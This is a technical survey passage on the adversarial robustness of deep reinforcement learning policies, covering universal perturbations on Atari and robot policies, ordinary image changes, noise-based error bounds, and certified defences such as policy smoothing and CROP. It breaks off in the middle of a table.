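Gross and colleagues treat random noise as a special kind of adversarial attack because both reveal a policy's sensitivity to particular inputs. An adversary could choose any noise within the budget, so the harm from noise is a lower bound on the worst case, though it can be far below it. For Hopper, noise caused about a third of the loss that the strongest attack caused, and for ANYmal about 3 per cent.

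## Sensitive directions shared across situations, and ordinary image changes that do the same harm

The argument about random directions depends on few directions being harmful. But a deep policy's gradient changes from frame to frame, so the harmful directions across a whole game could form a very large set. One can test this by computing a harmful direction for one frame and adding it to others. If it still does harm, the frames share that direction. Even if harmful directions are rare, a systematic change such as a brighter screen or a tilted camera may do harm far more often than random noise.

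### One direction for a whole game

In 2022, Korkmaz tested policies she had trained on six Atari games with double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values. She took a random frame from one episode and used either Carlini and Wagner's method or the elastic-net method to find a direction towards a nearby decision boundary. She scaled the perturbation to a fixed l2 length and added it to every observation in another episode. She compared this with three other perturbations of the same length: one computed separately for every frame, one taken from a different game, and Gaussian noise.

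The table gives the impact of each perturbation, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the worst score). "EN" stands for the elastic-net method and "CW" for Carlini and Wagner's.

| Game | Gaussian noise | New direction every frame (EN / CW) | One direction, same game (EN / CW) | One direction, other game (EN / CW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.92 |
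| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.82 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.97 |

Korkmaz chose the perturbation length so that Gaussian noise would have an insignificant effect. The low figures for noise therefore follow from the test's setup and do not independently measure the gap between noise and attack. The experiment tests whether an aimed perturbation is harmful at a length where noise is not.

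With the elastic-net method, a single reused direction had an impact of at least 0.5 in every game, reaching 0.96 in RoadRunner and 1.0 in Pong. Carlini and Wagner's method was less consistent, with an impact of only 0.12 in BankHeist, less than one standard error above noise, and 0.02 in JamesBond, slightly below noise. A direction that leads to a nearby boundary in one frame can therefore be harmless in the rest of the game.

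The averages cover ten episodes, with standard errors of about 0.06 or less except in TimePilot, where they reach 0.12. If all ten episodes used a direction from the same frame, these errors do not measure how much the result depends on which frame was chosen.

In four of the six games, one fixed elastic-net direction did more harm than a new direction for every frame. The difference was largest in JamesBond, at 0.61 against 0.10. In that game, the fixed direction kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped the player from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The new directions led to different actions in every frame. In CrazyClimber, the fixed direction left the player stuck in a position it could have escaped with almost any other action.

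Korkmaz also measured which actions the changed decisions went to. In CrazyClimber, 71 per cent went to a single action. In RoadRunner, 28 per cent went to the two actions that move the player directly left, whereas an even spread over all 18 actions would have given those two 11 per cent. This resembles her result for linear policies, where a shift along one action's weight vector forces that action in many states. The resemblance is weaker in TimePilot, where the most common action received only 19 per cent.

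### Other games and other training methods

Some directions did harm even in games they did not come from. Elastic-net directions from another game had impacts between 0.31 and 0.99. Carlini and Wagner's directions did great harm in RoadRunner and Pong, but no more harm than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

Korkmaz then took directions from ordinary policies and tested them on policies trained with SA-DDQN, which Zhang and colleagues designed in 2020 to make policies resistant to perturbations. SA-DDQN adds a penalty during training if a perturbation within the budget could make another action score higher than the preferred one.

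| Game played by the SA-DDQN policy | Gaussian noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The adversary's perturbations did at least four times as much harm as noise in every case, without access to these policies. In Pong, a direction from one network also had an impact of 1.0 on four variants of double DQN, which differed in architecture or in how they sampled past experience.

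Korkmaz concludes that the policies have learned the same "non-robust features", patterns that help predict good actions but that tiny changes can alter. These features would belong to the games rather than to any one network. The shape of the perturbations could also explain part of the transfer. Elastic-net perturbations change relatively few inputs, so they can look like small objects on the screen. For example, a perturbation of length 1 can change four numbers by 0.5 each, whereas Gaussian noise of the same length typically changes each of 28,224 numbers by about 0.006. Networks trained on different games may all react to small, sharp dots. Elastic-net directions usually transferred better between games than Carlini and Wagner's, which fits this explanation.

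Moving the same pixel changes to random positions could separate the two explanations. The rearranged perturbation would have the same length and number of altered pixels, but would no longer match the learned features. If it were still harmful, the concentrated shape would be enough to explain the harm.

### Perturbations designed to work everywhere

Korkmaz took her directions from single frames. An adversary can do better with a universal perturbation, a single perturbation that works on many frames. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, recorded one episode and kept the frames where the policy strongly preferred some actions over others. Their algorithm loops through these frames. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the action, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that succeeds,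 then clips the result to the l-infinity budget. It stops once the perturbation changes the action in 95 per cent of the frames.

They tested this attack on DQN, PPO and A2C policies for Pong, Breakout and Freeway. At budgets of 0.004 and above, it reduced the return by more than half in all nine cases, while random noise caused no significant drop at budgets up to 0.01. At 0.01, the DQN policy's return in Pong fell from 21 to −21. A stricter version, which adds the same pattern to all four frames in an observation, reduced that policy's return to −19.8. The fast gradient sign method, which fits its perturbation to each observation, was the most effective attack overall, so using a fixed perturbation sacrifices some effectiveness.

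Universal perturbations may work well on Atari partly because most of the screen stays the same from one frame to the next and episodes of the same game follow similar courses. Tekgul and colleagues tested a simpler method that averages the gradients from a few observations. On an image classifier, it changed at most 30 per cent of the labels on varied photographs, compared with 78 per cent for the established universal method. On Atari, both methods could destroy a policy's performance. A direction that works across a whole game is therefore weaker evidence of a shared weakness than one that works across varied scenes.

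The attack also worked on two simulated robots, Walker2d and Humanoid, but needed a budget of about 0.2. Tekgul and colleagues attribute this to their use of the critic's value estimate, because lowering that estimate does not necessarily make the policy choose a worse action.

CopyCAT, a 2020 attack, prepares a separate universal perturbation for each action. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), the adversary computes each perturbation in advance to make its target action as probable as possible over a set of recorded observations, then adds it to any observation without further computation. These perturbations serve the same purpose as the actions' weight vectors in a linear policy.

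Robot policies that use cameras are also vulnerable. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five kinds of robot-arm policy trained to imitate demonstrations of three tasks. For each policy, they computed a single perturbation of the camera image and left the joint readings unchanged. This reduced average task success by at least 65 per cent. Perturbations computed for one kind of policy also transferred to others, reducing success by up to 88, 99 and 100 per cent on the three tasks, though some transfers had little effect.

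### How many sensitive directions there are

A direction shared by many frames shows that their sensitive directions overlap, but not how many sensitive directions there are. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated this number for DreamerV3, which chooses actions from an internal memory that it updates with each image. They computed 600 perturbations along an episode, each designed to lower the critic's value estimate. Using singular value decomposition, they found that 32 directions accounted for over 95 per cent of the perturbations' total squared length, although each image contains 12,288 numbers.

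If only those 32 directions mattered, random noise would typically have √(32/12,288), or about 5 per cent, of its length in the subspace they span. The noise would need to be about 20 times as long as an aimed perturbation to have as large a component there.

To check whether these directions were special, Wang and colleagues compared an attack restricted to them with one restricted to 32 random directions. On a walking task, the first attack lowered the reward by 26.07 per cent and the second by 6.90 per cent. The second attack was semi-random, because it still searched for the best combination of the random directions. An attack that could change every pixel lowered the reward by only 12.61 per cent, so limiting the search to useful directions made the attack more effective.

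There are probably more than 32 harmful directions. A set of 600 perturbations can span at most 600 directions, and perturbations from neighbouring frames of one episode are likely to be similar. Other searches might find harmful directions that this one missed. The experiments used one kind of agent, only five episodes per result, and a perturbation budget of 24/255, far larger than in most Atari tests.

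Some directions change an agent's behaviour without doing much harm, however. When Wang and colleagues derived the 32 directions from the agent's prediction of its next reward, the attack changed the action probabilities nearly as much as the original attack did, but lowered the total reward by only 4.84 per cent. Counting the directions that change the policy's actions would therefore overstate how many substantially lower the total reward.

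Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the main sensitive direction stays the same between runs. For every frame in a run, she computed the gradient g of the loss that measures how far the policy moves from its preferred action. The principal direction is the unit vector z that gives the largest average value of ⟨z, g⟩². She then computed the same average using the first run's gradients and the principal direction from a second run, and divided it by the first run's maximum. A ratio of 1 means the second run's direction fits the first run as well as any direction could.

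| Game | Repeat run | Carlini–Wagner attack | Brightness and contrast | Rotation | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Even Pong's 0.49 for a repeat run is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the principal direction captures a share f of the gradients' total squared length, a random direction has an average quotient of 1/(fn). That average would equal 0.49 only if f were about 2/n, twice the share of an average direction. The quotient does not determine f, though, so we cannot use it to work out how many other directions matter.

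The remaining columns show that the principal direction often changes when the images change. A policy may have few sensitive directions under normal conditions and different ones when the screen is blurred. But the quotient can be low after a rotation even if the policy still relies on the same feature, because the rotation can move that feature to other pixels.

### Ordinary changes to the image

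*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compares Carlini and Wagner's attack with six simple image changes that require no gradients and no access to the network. The changes are altered brightness and contrast, blurring, compression artefacts, rotation by 1.4 to 5 degrees, a perspective transformation that moves the corners by at most three pixels, and a shift of one or two pixels horizontally, vertically or both.

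She used LPIPS to measure how different each image looked. LPIPS compares the internal activations of an image-recognition network and approximates human judgements of similarity. The table gives the impact on ordinary double DQN policies over ten runs, with the LPIPS distance in brackets.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.98 (0.07) | 0.45 (0.26) | 1.00 (0.61) | 0.93 (0.27) | 0.57 (0.13) |
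| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 (0.03) | 0.91 (0.01) | 1.00 (0.22) | 0.95 (0.21) | 0.66 (0.10) |
| Blur | 0.98 (0.17) | 0.64 (0.07) | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.95 (0.14) | 0.59 (0.20) |
| Rotation | 1.00 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.03) | 0.99 (0.10) | 0.94 (0.04) | 0.58 (0.10) |
| Shift | 0.99 (0.05) | 0.87 (0.07) | 1.00 (0.25) | 0.94 (0.09) | 0.62 (0.12) |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.88 (0.13) | 0.96 (0.25) | 0.80 (0.23) | 0.58 (0.16) |
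| Perspective | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.87 (0.01) | 1.00 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.04) |

The ordinary changes matched or exceeded the attack's impact in 24 of the 30 comparisons, and had a smaller perceptual distance in 27. Most differences in impact are too small to rank the changes, because nearly every policy in BankHeist, Pong and Riverraid was close to the worst score. The clearest exception is JamesBond, where the average score was 285 under the attack and 45 under the change in brightness and contrast, a difference of about nine standard errors.

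The comparison of perceptual distances depends on the attack. Carlini and Wagner's perturbation had a distance of 0.61 in Pong, the largest in the table, but Sun and colleagues defeated another Pong policy with changes of a twentieth of a grey level. A stronger attack could therefore be far less visible than any of these ordinary changes.

Some of the changes may also remove information that any player would need. The blur replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which in Pong is a 3 × 3 square. This erases any object that covers fewer than five of the nine pixels in every such square. On an 84 × 84 screen, Pong's ball is a pixel or two across, so blurring at that resolution would delete it. In Riverraid, the brightness and contrast change multiplies each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which turns every pixel below about 115 out of 255 black. Small shifts and rotations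 are better evidence of fragility because they preserve almost all the information, and a person could still play with the screen moved by one pixel.

Korkmaz chose the settings separately for each game. If she tried several and kept those that did the most harm, the changes were partly adversarial, even without gradients. But she used the same settings on policies trained by two other methods, and most had an impact close to 1 there too, so the settings were not merely fitted to one network. The main results still come from ten runs per setting and one family of DQN policies. LPIPS was developed on photographs, so it may not accurately measure how people see small game screens.

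### Why random noise does not represent these changes

Korkmaz concludes that high-sensitivity directions are "more abundant" than attacks alone suggest. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that harmful directions are rare, because she defined high-sensitivity directions differently in 2023 than in 2022. The 2023 definition limits perceptual distance instead of l2 length, and no longer requires a random perturbation of equal length to be harmless. It also allows the perturbation to depend on the frame. For example, a one-pixel shift changes different pixels when the objects on the screen move.

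A change that looks small can be very large in l2 length. In BankHeist, the brightness setting raises every pixel by at least 40 of the 255 grey levels, capped at white. Ignoring the cap, the perturbation has a length of at least 0.157 × 168, or about 26. The attack that defeated the Pong DQN had a length of at most 0.034. Even a one-pixel shift is large by comparison. Shifting a single white pixel by one position on a black background changes two inputs by 1 in each frame, which gives a length of 1.4 for one frame and 2.8 for the four frames of an observation.

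Gaussian noise with the same l2 norm as the BankHeist brightening would have a standard deviation of at least 0.157. That is over five times the root-mean-square size of the noise that severely reduced the Pong score in Kos and Song's experiment, so it would probably do great harm as well. Korkmaz's 2023 table has no row for Gaussian noise, at equal l2 norm or at equal perceptual distance, so her results do not show that the ordinary image changes are more harmful than noise of the same size.

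They do show that tests with small random noise miss these changes. In an observation with 28,224 inputs, noise with a standard deviation of 0.157 shifts the average brightness by only about 0.157/√28,224, or 0.0009, because its positive and negative entries mostly cancel. Random noise also contains little of the other smooth changes. A perspective transformation has eight parameters, which cover shifts and rotations, and brightness and contrast add two more. Small versions of these changes around any one frame therefore span at most ten dimensions, and random noise has only about 2 per cent of its length in a subspace of that size.

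Harmful directions can therefore be rare among all possible directions and still be common in practice. A loose camera mount, for example, directly produces a small rotation that random noise would be unlikely to produce. The chance of a policy meeting a harmful change depends on what causes the disturbances, and near-orthogonality is enough to determine that chance only for noise that favours no direction.

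Korkmaz's frequency analysis supports this distinction. Carlini and Wagner's attack mainly added fine detail, compression removed fine detail, and the changes in brightness and perspective altered the image's broad patterns. Independent pixel noise spreads its energy evenly over all scales, so little of it goes into any one broad pattern.

### Policies trained to resist attacks

Korkmaz also tested the six changes on policies trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL. At the settings in the table above, these policies did about as badly as ordinary ones in BankHeist and Pong, except that blur had an impact of only 0.003 on the SA-DDQN policy for BankHeist, compared with 0.98 on the ordinary policy. Most of the other impacts were too close to 1 to tell which policy was more fragile.

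Korkmaz also tested weaker changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 grey levels of brightness made an adversarially trained policy collapse but had a negligible effect on an ordinary one. After varying contrast, rotation and compression as well, she concluded that ordinary policies were more robust over a wide range of settings. She suggests that training against finely detailed perturbations leaves a policy more vulnerable to other kinds of change.

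The ordinary policies are not necessarily more robust overall. Adding 3.1 grey levels changes each input by 0.012. In the tests by Tekgul and colleagues, an SA-DDQN-type policy for Pong kept its perfect score under every attack at a budget of 0.01, while an undefended policy lost almost every point. At 0.02, the defended policy failed too, with scores between −14.6 and −21. A policy that keeps its action under every perturbation within an l-infinity budget must also keep it when the whole screen brightens by an amount within that budget. The training can therefore protect against small brightness changes but make the policy worse at handling larger ones, which an ordinary policy may tolerate.

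Korkmaz's 2024 analysis found that SA-DDQN policies still had sensitive directions, but concentrated on different parts of the screen than those of ordinary policies. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of their gradient also varied more from frame to frame than for ordinary policies. An average over many frames could therefore hide a few moments of extreme sensitivity.

More recent tests on robots confirm that resistance to one kind of image change is a poor predictor of resistance to another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies for a simulated robot hand. PIE-G lost only modestly more performance as changes to colours and moving backgrounds became harder, but it lost far more as changes to the camera view became harder. Two other policies, VRL3 and CURL, failed almost completely under the colour and background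 changes and kept more of their performance when the camera view changed.

*REDACT* (2026) found that, for legged robots with depth cameras, adding corrupted images to the training data did not reliably protect a policy against kinds of corruption that were not in that data. Training on images with irregular patches of missing depth readings even made one policy less robust to "flying pixels" (stray false readings).

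## What failures under random noise imply about the nearest targeted failure

Random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, so a policy can pass many noise tests and still fail under attack. But if noise causes even occasional failures, high-dimensional geometry limits how far away the nearest failure can be. If 1 per cent of noisy observations make a policy fail, most of the others lie very close to an observation that would make it fail.

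### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Start from a clean observation x and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every input. Let E be the set of observations where the policy makes an error, for instance by taking a different action from the one it takes at x. Let μ be the probability that the noisy observation falls in E. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any set E with μ below one half:

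median distance from a noisy observation to E ≤ −s Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, if the error rate is 1 per cent, at least half of all noisy observations lie within 2.33s of an error.

The inequality is an equality when E is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. In that case, only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is s regardless of the number of inputs. If noise crosses the boundary 1 per cent of the time, the boundary must be 2.33s from x, and the median distance from a noisy observation to E is also 2.33s. For a set of any other shape that noise reaches equally often, the median distance can't be greater.

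The number of inputs n affects only the length of the noise, which is typically s√n, or 168s for an Atari observation.

| Error rate under noise | Median distance to an error, at most | Noise length ÷ that distance (n = 28,224) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28s | 131 |
| 1% | 2.33s | 72 |
| 0.1% | 3.09s | 54 |
| One in a million | 4.75s | 35 |
| One in a billion | 6.00s | 28 |

Cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to one in a million only doubles the distance.

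The inequality also applies to whole episodes if E is the set of noise sequences that lead to a low return, with the game's own randomness held fixed. If 1 per cent of noise sequences lead to a low return, at least half of all sequences are within 2.33s of one that does. By comparison, the noise over 1,000 steps of an Atari game has a total length of about 5,300s. An attacker would have to know the noise in advance to exploit this directly.

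### From noisy observations to clean ones

The inequality does not bound the distance from the clean observation, where an attacker usually starts, to the nearest error. If the boundary is flat, that distance is exactly −sΦ⁻¹(μ). In an example from Ford and colleagues, a linear classifier errs on 1 per cent of images under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per input, so its nearest error is 0.23 away. With three inputs, typical noise has a length of 0.17, which is less than that distance. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 photograph, it has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the error.

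If the boundary is curved, failures under random noise may not imply a nearby targeted failure. Suppose the policy errs everywhere outside a sphere of radius 169.6s centred on a clean Atari observation. The length of the noise varies by only about 0.7s around 168s, so about 1 per cent of draws land outside the sphere. The median noisy observation is about 1.6s from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean observation is 169.6s from one, so a targeted perturbation must be about as large as a random one to cause an error.

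Ford and colleagues tested how closely trained image classifiers follow the flat case. For each test image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level that gives a 1 per cent error rate and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the flat prediction. A CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The search can miss nearer errors, so these distances are only upper limits.

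Such a prediction can be reasonable for the kind of failure counted and still miss a much closer one. In one ImageNet example, noise of 0.08 per input, with a length of about 31, made a network label a picture "miniature poodle" in 0.1 per cent of draws. The distance to that label predicted by assuming a flat boundary was 0.246, and a targeted attack produced the label at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about eight times closer.

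They also tested the inequality itself by searching for errors near 1,000 noisy copies of each image. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was already close to the maximum that the error rate under noise allows. Moving errors farther from noisy images would therefore require reducing that error rate.

The two kinds of robustness are linked because, if the median noisy observation is at least a distance d from any error, the error rate under noise cannot exceed Φ(−d/s). A defence that moves errors away from noisy inputs must therefore also reduce failures under sufficiently large noise. Ford and colleagues propose using accuracy under noise to check new defences. Earlier work had shown that several defences, including JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, obstruct gradient searches without removing the errors. When Ford and colleagues tested these defences, none improved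 accuracy under noise.

The check can mislead when a network's boundaries are far from flat. A handwritten-digit classifier trained against attacks became more robust to small perturbations but not to noise.

### What a passed noise test leaves open

If a policy makes no error in N noisy trials, its error rate is below 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. At that bound, 1,000 trials imply that a flat boundary must be at least 2.75s from the clean observation, which is 1/61 of the noise length for Atari. A million trials raise this minimum distance to 4.53s, or 1/37 of the noise length. If the boundary's shape is unknown, the trials don't establish a minimum distance, because a small region of errors right beside the clean observation can have a probability too low for any test to detect.

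In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where this happens. The data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network must decide which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

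Here the random test draws new data points instead of adding noise, but a similar inequality applies. On the unit sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate. Ten million correct answers on the inner sphere are still consistent with an error rate of 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the average distance is at most about 0.22, however the errors are arranged.

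Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and five amounts of data. Whenever they could measure a network's error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate, so an architecture that rearranged its errors without reducing the error rate could have increased the distance only slightly.

High dimension does not make errors inevitable. A simpler network that could represent the correct boundary exactly learned the task perfectly from unlimited data, leaving no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million trials, but its boundary was wrong along more than half of the 500 axes. When the experimenters repeated the first experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, they searched for errors and found none. Some may still have existed, but the result fits the expectation that a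 random test misses less when there are few input dimensions.

### Real observations may not be concentrated

The spheres are a special case because their points spread evenly in all directions. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that theories that derive vulnerability from ordinary test error assume the data within each class are concentrated in this sense. Game observations may not meet this assumption. If a policy errs only on a bonus level that makes up 1 per cent of its frames, and those frames look nothing like the rest, the other 99 per cent may be far from any error.

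The Gaussian inequality avoids this objection because the experimenter chooses the noise. But extending it to the clean observations that occur in play requires nearly flat boundaries. Kos and Song's map of a Pong policy shows a patchwork, which is reason to doubt that policies have such boundaries.

Dohmatob also proves limits that apply to every classifier, including one that makes no errors on clean data. These limits depend on how much the classes overlap once an attacker can move each point, and they too require assumptions about the data distribution.

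### A guarantee for a policy that adds its own noise

Noise can provide a guarantee if the policy also uses it in operation. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy acts on it. They limit the attacker's total budget B, which is the square root of the sum of the squared l2 lengths of all the perturbations in an episode. The attacker may spend it evenly or save it for the moments that matter most. If the noisy policy wins with probability p when nobody attacks it, then

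probability of winning under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/s).

The formula is easiest to derive for an attacker who fixes every perturbation before the episode. The noise over the whole episode is then one long Gaussian vector, and the attack shifts its centre by at most B. The worst case is a flat boundary between winning and losing noise sequences, with the shift perpendicular to it, toward the losing side. Neither the number of inputs nor the number of steps appears in the formula.

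This argument fails if the attacker adapts. The policy's actions reveal something about the noise it has just added, and the attacker can use that information to choose the next perturbation. Later shifts then depend on earlier noise, so the noise and attack together no longer form a shifted Gaussian.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula still holds. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by randomising, then work backwards from the end of the episode. Once the history is fixed, the last perturbation is an ordinary shift whose worst-case effect depends only on its length, so they can move its share of the budget to the previous step without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this moves the whole budget to a single input at the first step, where the attack is a one-dimensional shift and the simple formula applies.

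The table gives the guaranteed probability of winning.

| Winning probability without attack | B = 0.5s | B = s | B = 2s | B = 3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game that reaches the bound exactly, so no better formula is possible without knowing more about the game. For games with many possible scores, they bound the probability of exceeding each score and combine the results into a bound on the average score. Their bounds hold even when an attack changes individual actions, whereas certifying every action separately gives no useful guarantee about the return once a single step fails.

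### What the guarantee costs

The tester must estimate p by running episodes, and Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 for each certificate. Even if the policy wins all of them, this supports only p ≥ 0.9997, and the guaranteed chance of winning falls below one half at B = 3.43s. A million straight wins would raise that threshold to 4.53s.

On one graphics card, a single round of Pong took about 0.4 seconds, so 10,000 rounds take a little over an hour. Playing 10,000 full games takes 11 to 13 hours for each noise level.

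In single-round Pong and cart-pole, the guaranteed average reward of the noisy policy was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under a practical attack. An attack on the noisy policy did much less damage than the guarantee allows. Either the guarantee is below the true worst case in these games or the attack was weak.

The guarantee is weakest against attacks that change every pixel a little. A round of Pong lasts about 100 steps, and each new frame has 7,056 pixels, so changing every pixel by ε throughout the round gives a total length B of ε√705,600 = 840ε. To keep B no larger than s, the noise per pixel must be at least 840 times the attack's change per pixel. An attack with a budget of 0.0002 defeated the Pong DQN. For that budget, s would have to be at least about 0.17, and the policy would have to play well despite that noise.

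This gets worse in longer games, and the method gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong. The formula allows for a worst case in which one perturbation affects all later rewards, but a lost rally in Pong has little effect on the next one. The budget an attacker needs to lower the average score grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the noise the policy can tolerate stays the same.

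The cart-pole tests also compare policies that perform the same task with different numbers of inputs, which is rare. An undefended policy that received five frames (20 numbers) was much more vulnerable than one that received a single frame (4 numbers). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the extra inputs are the reason, but each perturbed frame also stayed in the five-frame policy's input for five steps, so one perturbation could affect five decisions.

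### Certifying single decisions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average a DQN's Q-values over many noisy copies of each observation and take the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. No perturbation shorter than

r = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can change the action. The reason is that averaging makes sΦ⁻¹(q) a smooth function of the observation, so a perturbation of length r can change it by at most r. To overtake, the second action must close the gap by rising while the first falls, which explains the division by two.

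A single action in a game seldom changes the total reward much, so the actions often have similar Q-values and the radius r is small. With q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.5, r is 0.127s. Wu and colleagues estimated the averages from 10,000 noisy copies, and allowing for sampling error reduces r to 0.096s. If the two averages differ by less than about 2.4 per cent of the range, the method cannot certify the action. Each step requires 10,000 evaluations of the network, so an episode of 500 steps requires 5 million.

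More noise increases the radius for a given pair of averages, but it also brings the averages closer together. Freeway policies tolerated s = 1, while most Pong policies needed s between 0.01 and 0.03. The radii in Pong rose and fell periodically during play.

Wu and colleagues also give two kinds of guarantee on the return. For one, they run 10,000 noisy episodes and use a low percentile of the returns as a lower bound on the median return under attack. Over 500 steps, this bound can cover perturbations of at most about 0.15s per step. At s = 0.03 the limit is 0.0046, which is smaller than the perturbation from changing every pixel of one frame by 0.0002, whose length is 0.017. Their proof doesn't cover attackers who adapt, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same bound for those attackers if B is the budget per step times the square root of the number of steps.

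The other guarantee uses the certified radii to list every action an attacker could cause at each step, then searches all the resulting episodes for the lowest return. It covers adaptive attackers but assumes a deterministic game and one starting state, and the search can grow exponentially. In Pong, the guaranteed return was non-zero only for small amounts of noise and small attacks. Confidence in the guarantee also falls with every attackable state the search relies on. If each radius holds with 95 per cent confidence, confidence in the whole guarantee is below 50 per cent after 14 such states.

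### Later certificates

*CROP* and policy smoothing both bound the average return through looser intermediate steps. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds it directly by solving an optimisation problem, and also covers perturbation limits in other norms.

More recent work tries to increase the guarantee as well as compute it. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) aims to maximise the certified radius. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, address the problem that a good average return can hide occasional disasters. They certify the quantity

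(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where R is the return and β is negative. For small β, this is approximately the average return plus β/2 times its variance, so a policy with erratic results scores lower. If returns are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, β = −0.05 gives a value of 90.

Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large perturbation budgets, even when Li and colleagues certified the plain average. Too much aversion lowered them again because the policies became overly cautious.

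## Training with random noise and training against an adversary

The guarantee from policy smoothing holds only while the policy keeps adding noise to its observations. Developers can also add noise only during training, hoping to make the finished policy less sensitive to its input, or train the policy on perturbations computed by an adversary. These two training methods favour different policies, and for a linear model one can calculate the difference exactly.

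### Two penalties on the weights

Suppose a linear model predicts a target y by ⟨w, x⟩, and let e = y − ⟨w, x⟩ be its error on a clean input. If η is independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in every entry, the error becomes e − ⟨w, η⟩. The cross term averages to zero, so the expected squared error is

E(e − ⟨w, η⟩)² = e² + σ²‖w‖₂².

Training on noisy inputs is therefore the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the squared l2 norm of the weights.

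An adversary with an l-infinity budget ε can give ⟨w, η⟩ any value between −ε‖w‖₁ and ε‖w‖₁. The worst value adds to the existing error, which gives

(|e| + ε‖w‖₁)² = e² + 2ε|e|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁².

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) uses this formula, in which the penalty depends on the l1 norm. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) points out that the formula closely resembles the lasso, a regression method that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the squared error and tends to set many weights to zero.

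The penalties differ greatly in size. With 28,224 weights of 1/168 each, a budget of 0.0002 and a clean error of 0.1, the adversary raises the squared error by 78 per cent. Sign noise with the same budget raises it by 0.0004 per cent, which is too little to affect training.

Larger noise would increase the penalty but still favour different weights. Suppose the target is a signal z, one input equals z, and 100 other inputs each equal 0.2z. Many combinations of weights reproduce z exactly. The table compares the combination with the smallest l2 norm to the one with the smallest l1 norm.

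| Weights | Strong input | Each weak input | Typical change under noise | Worst change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
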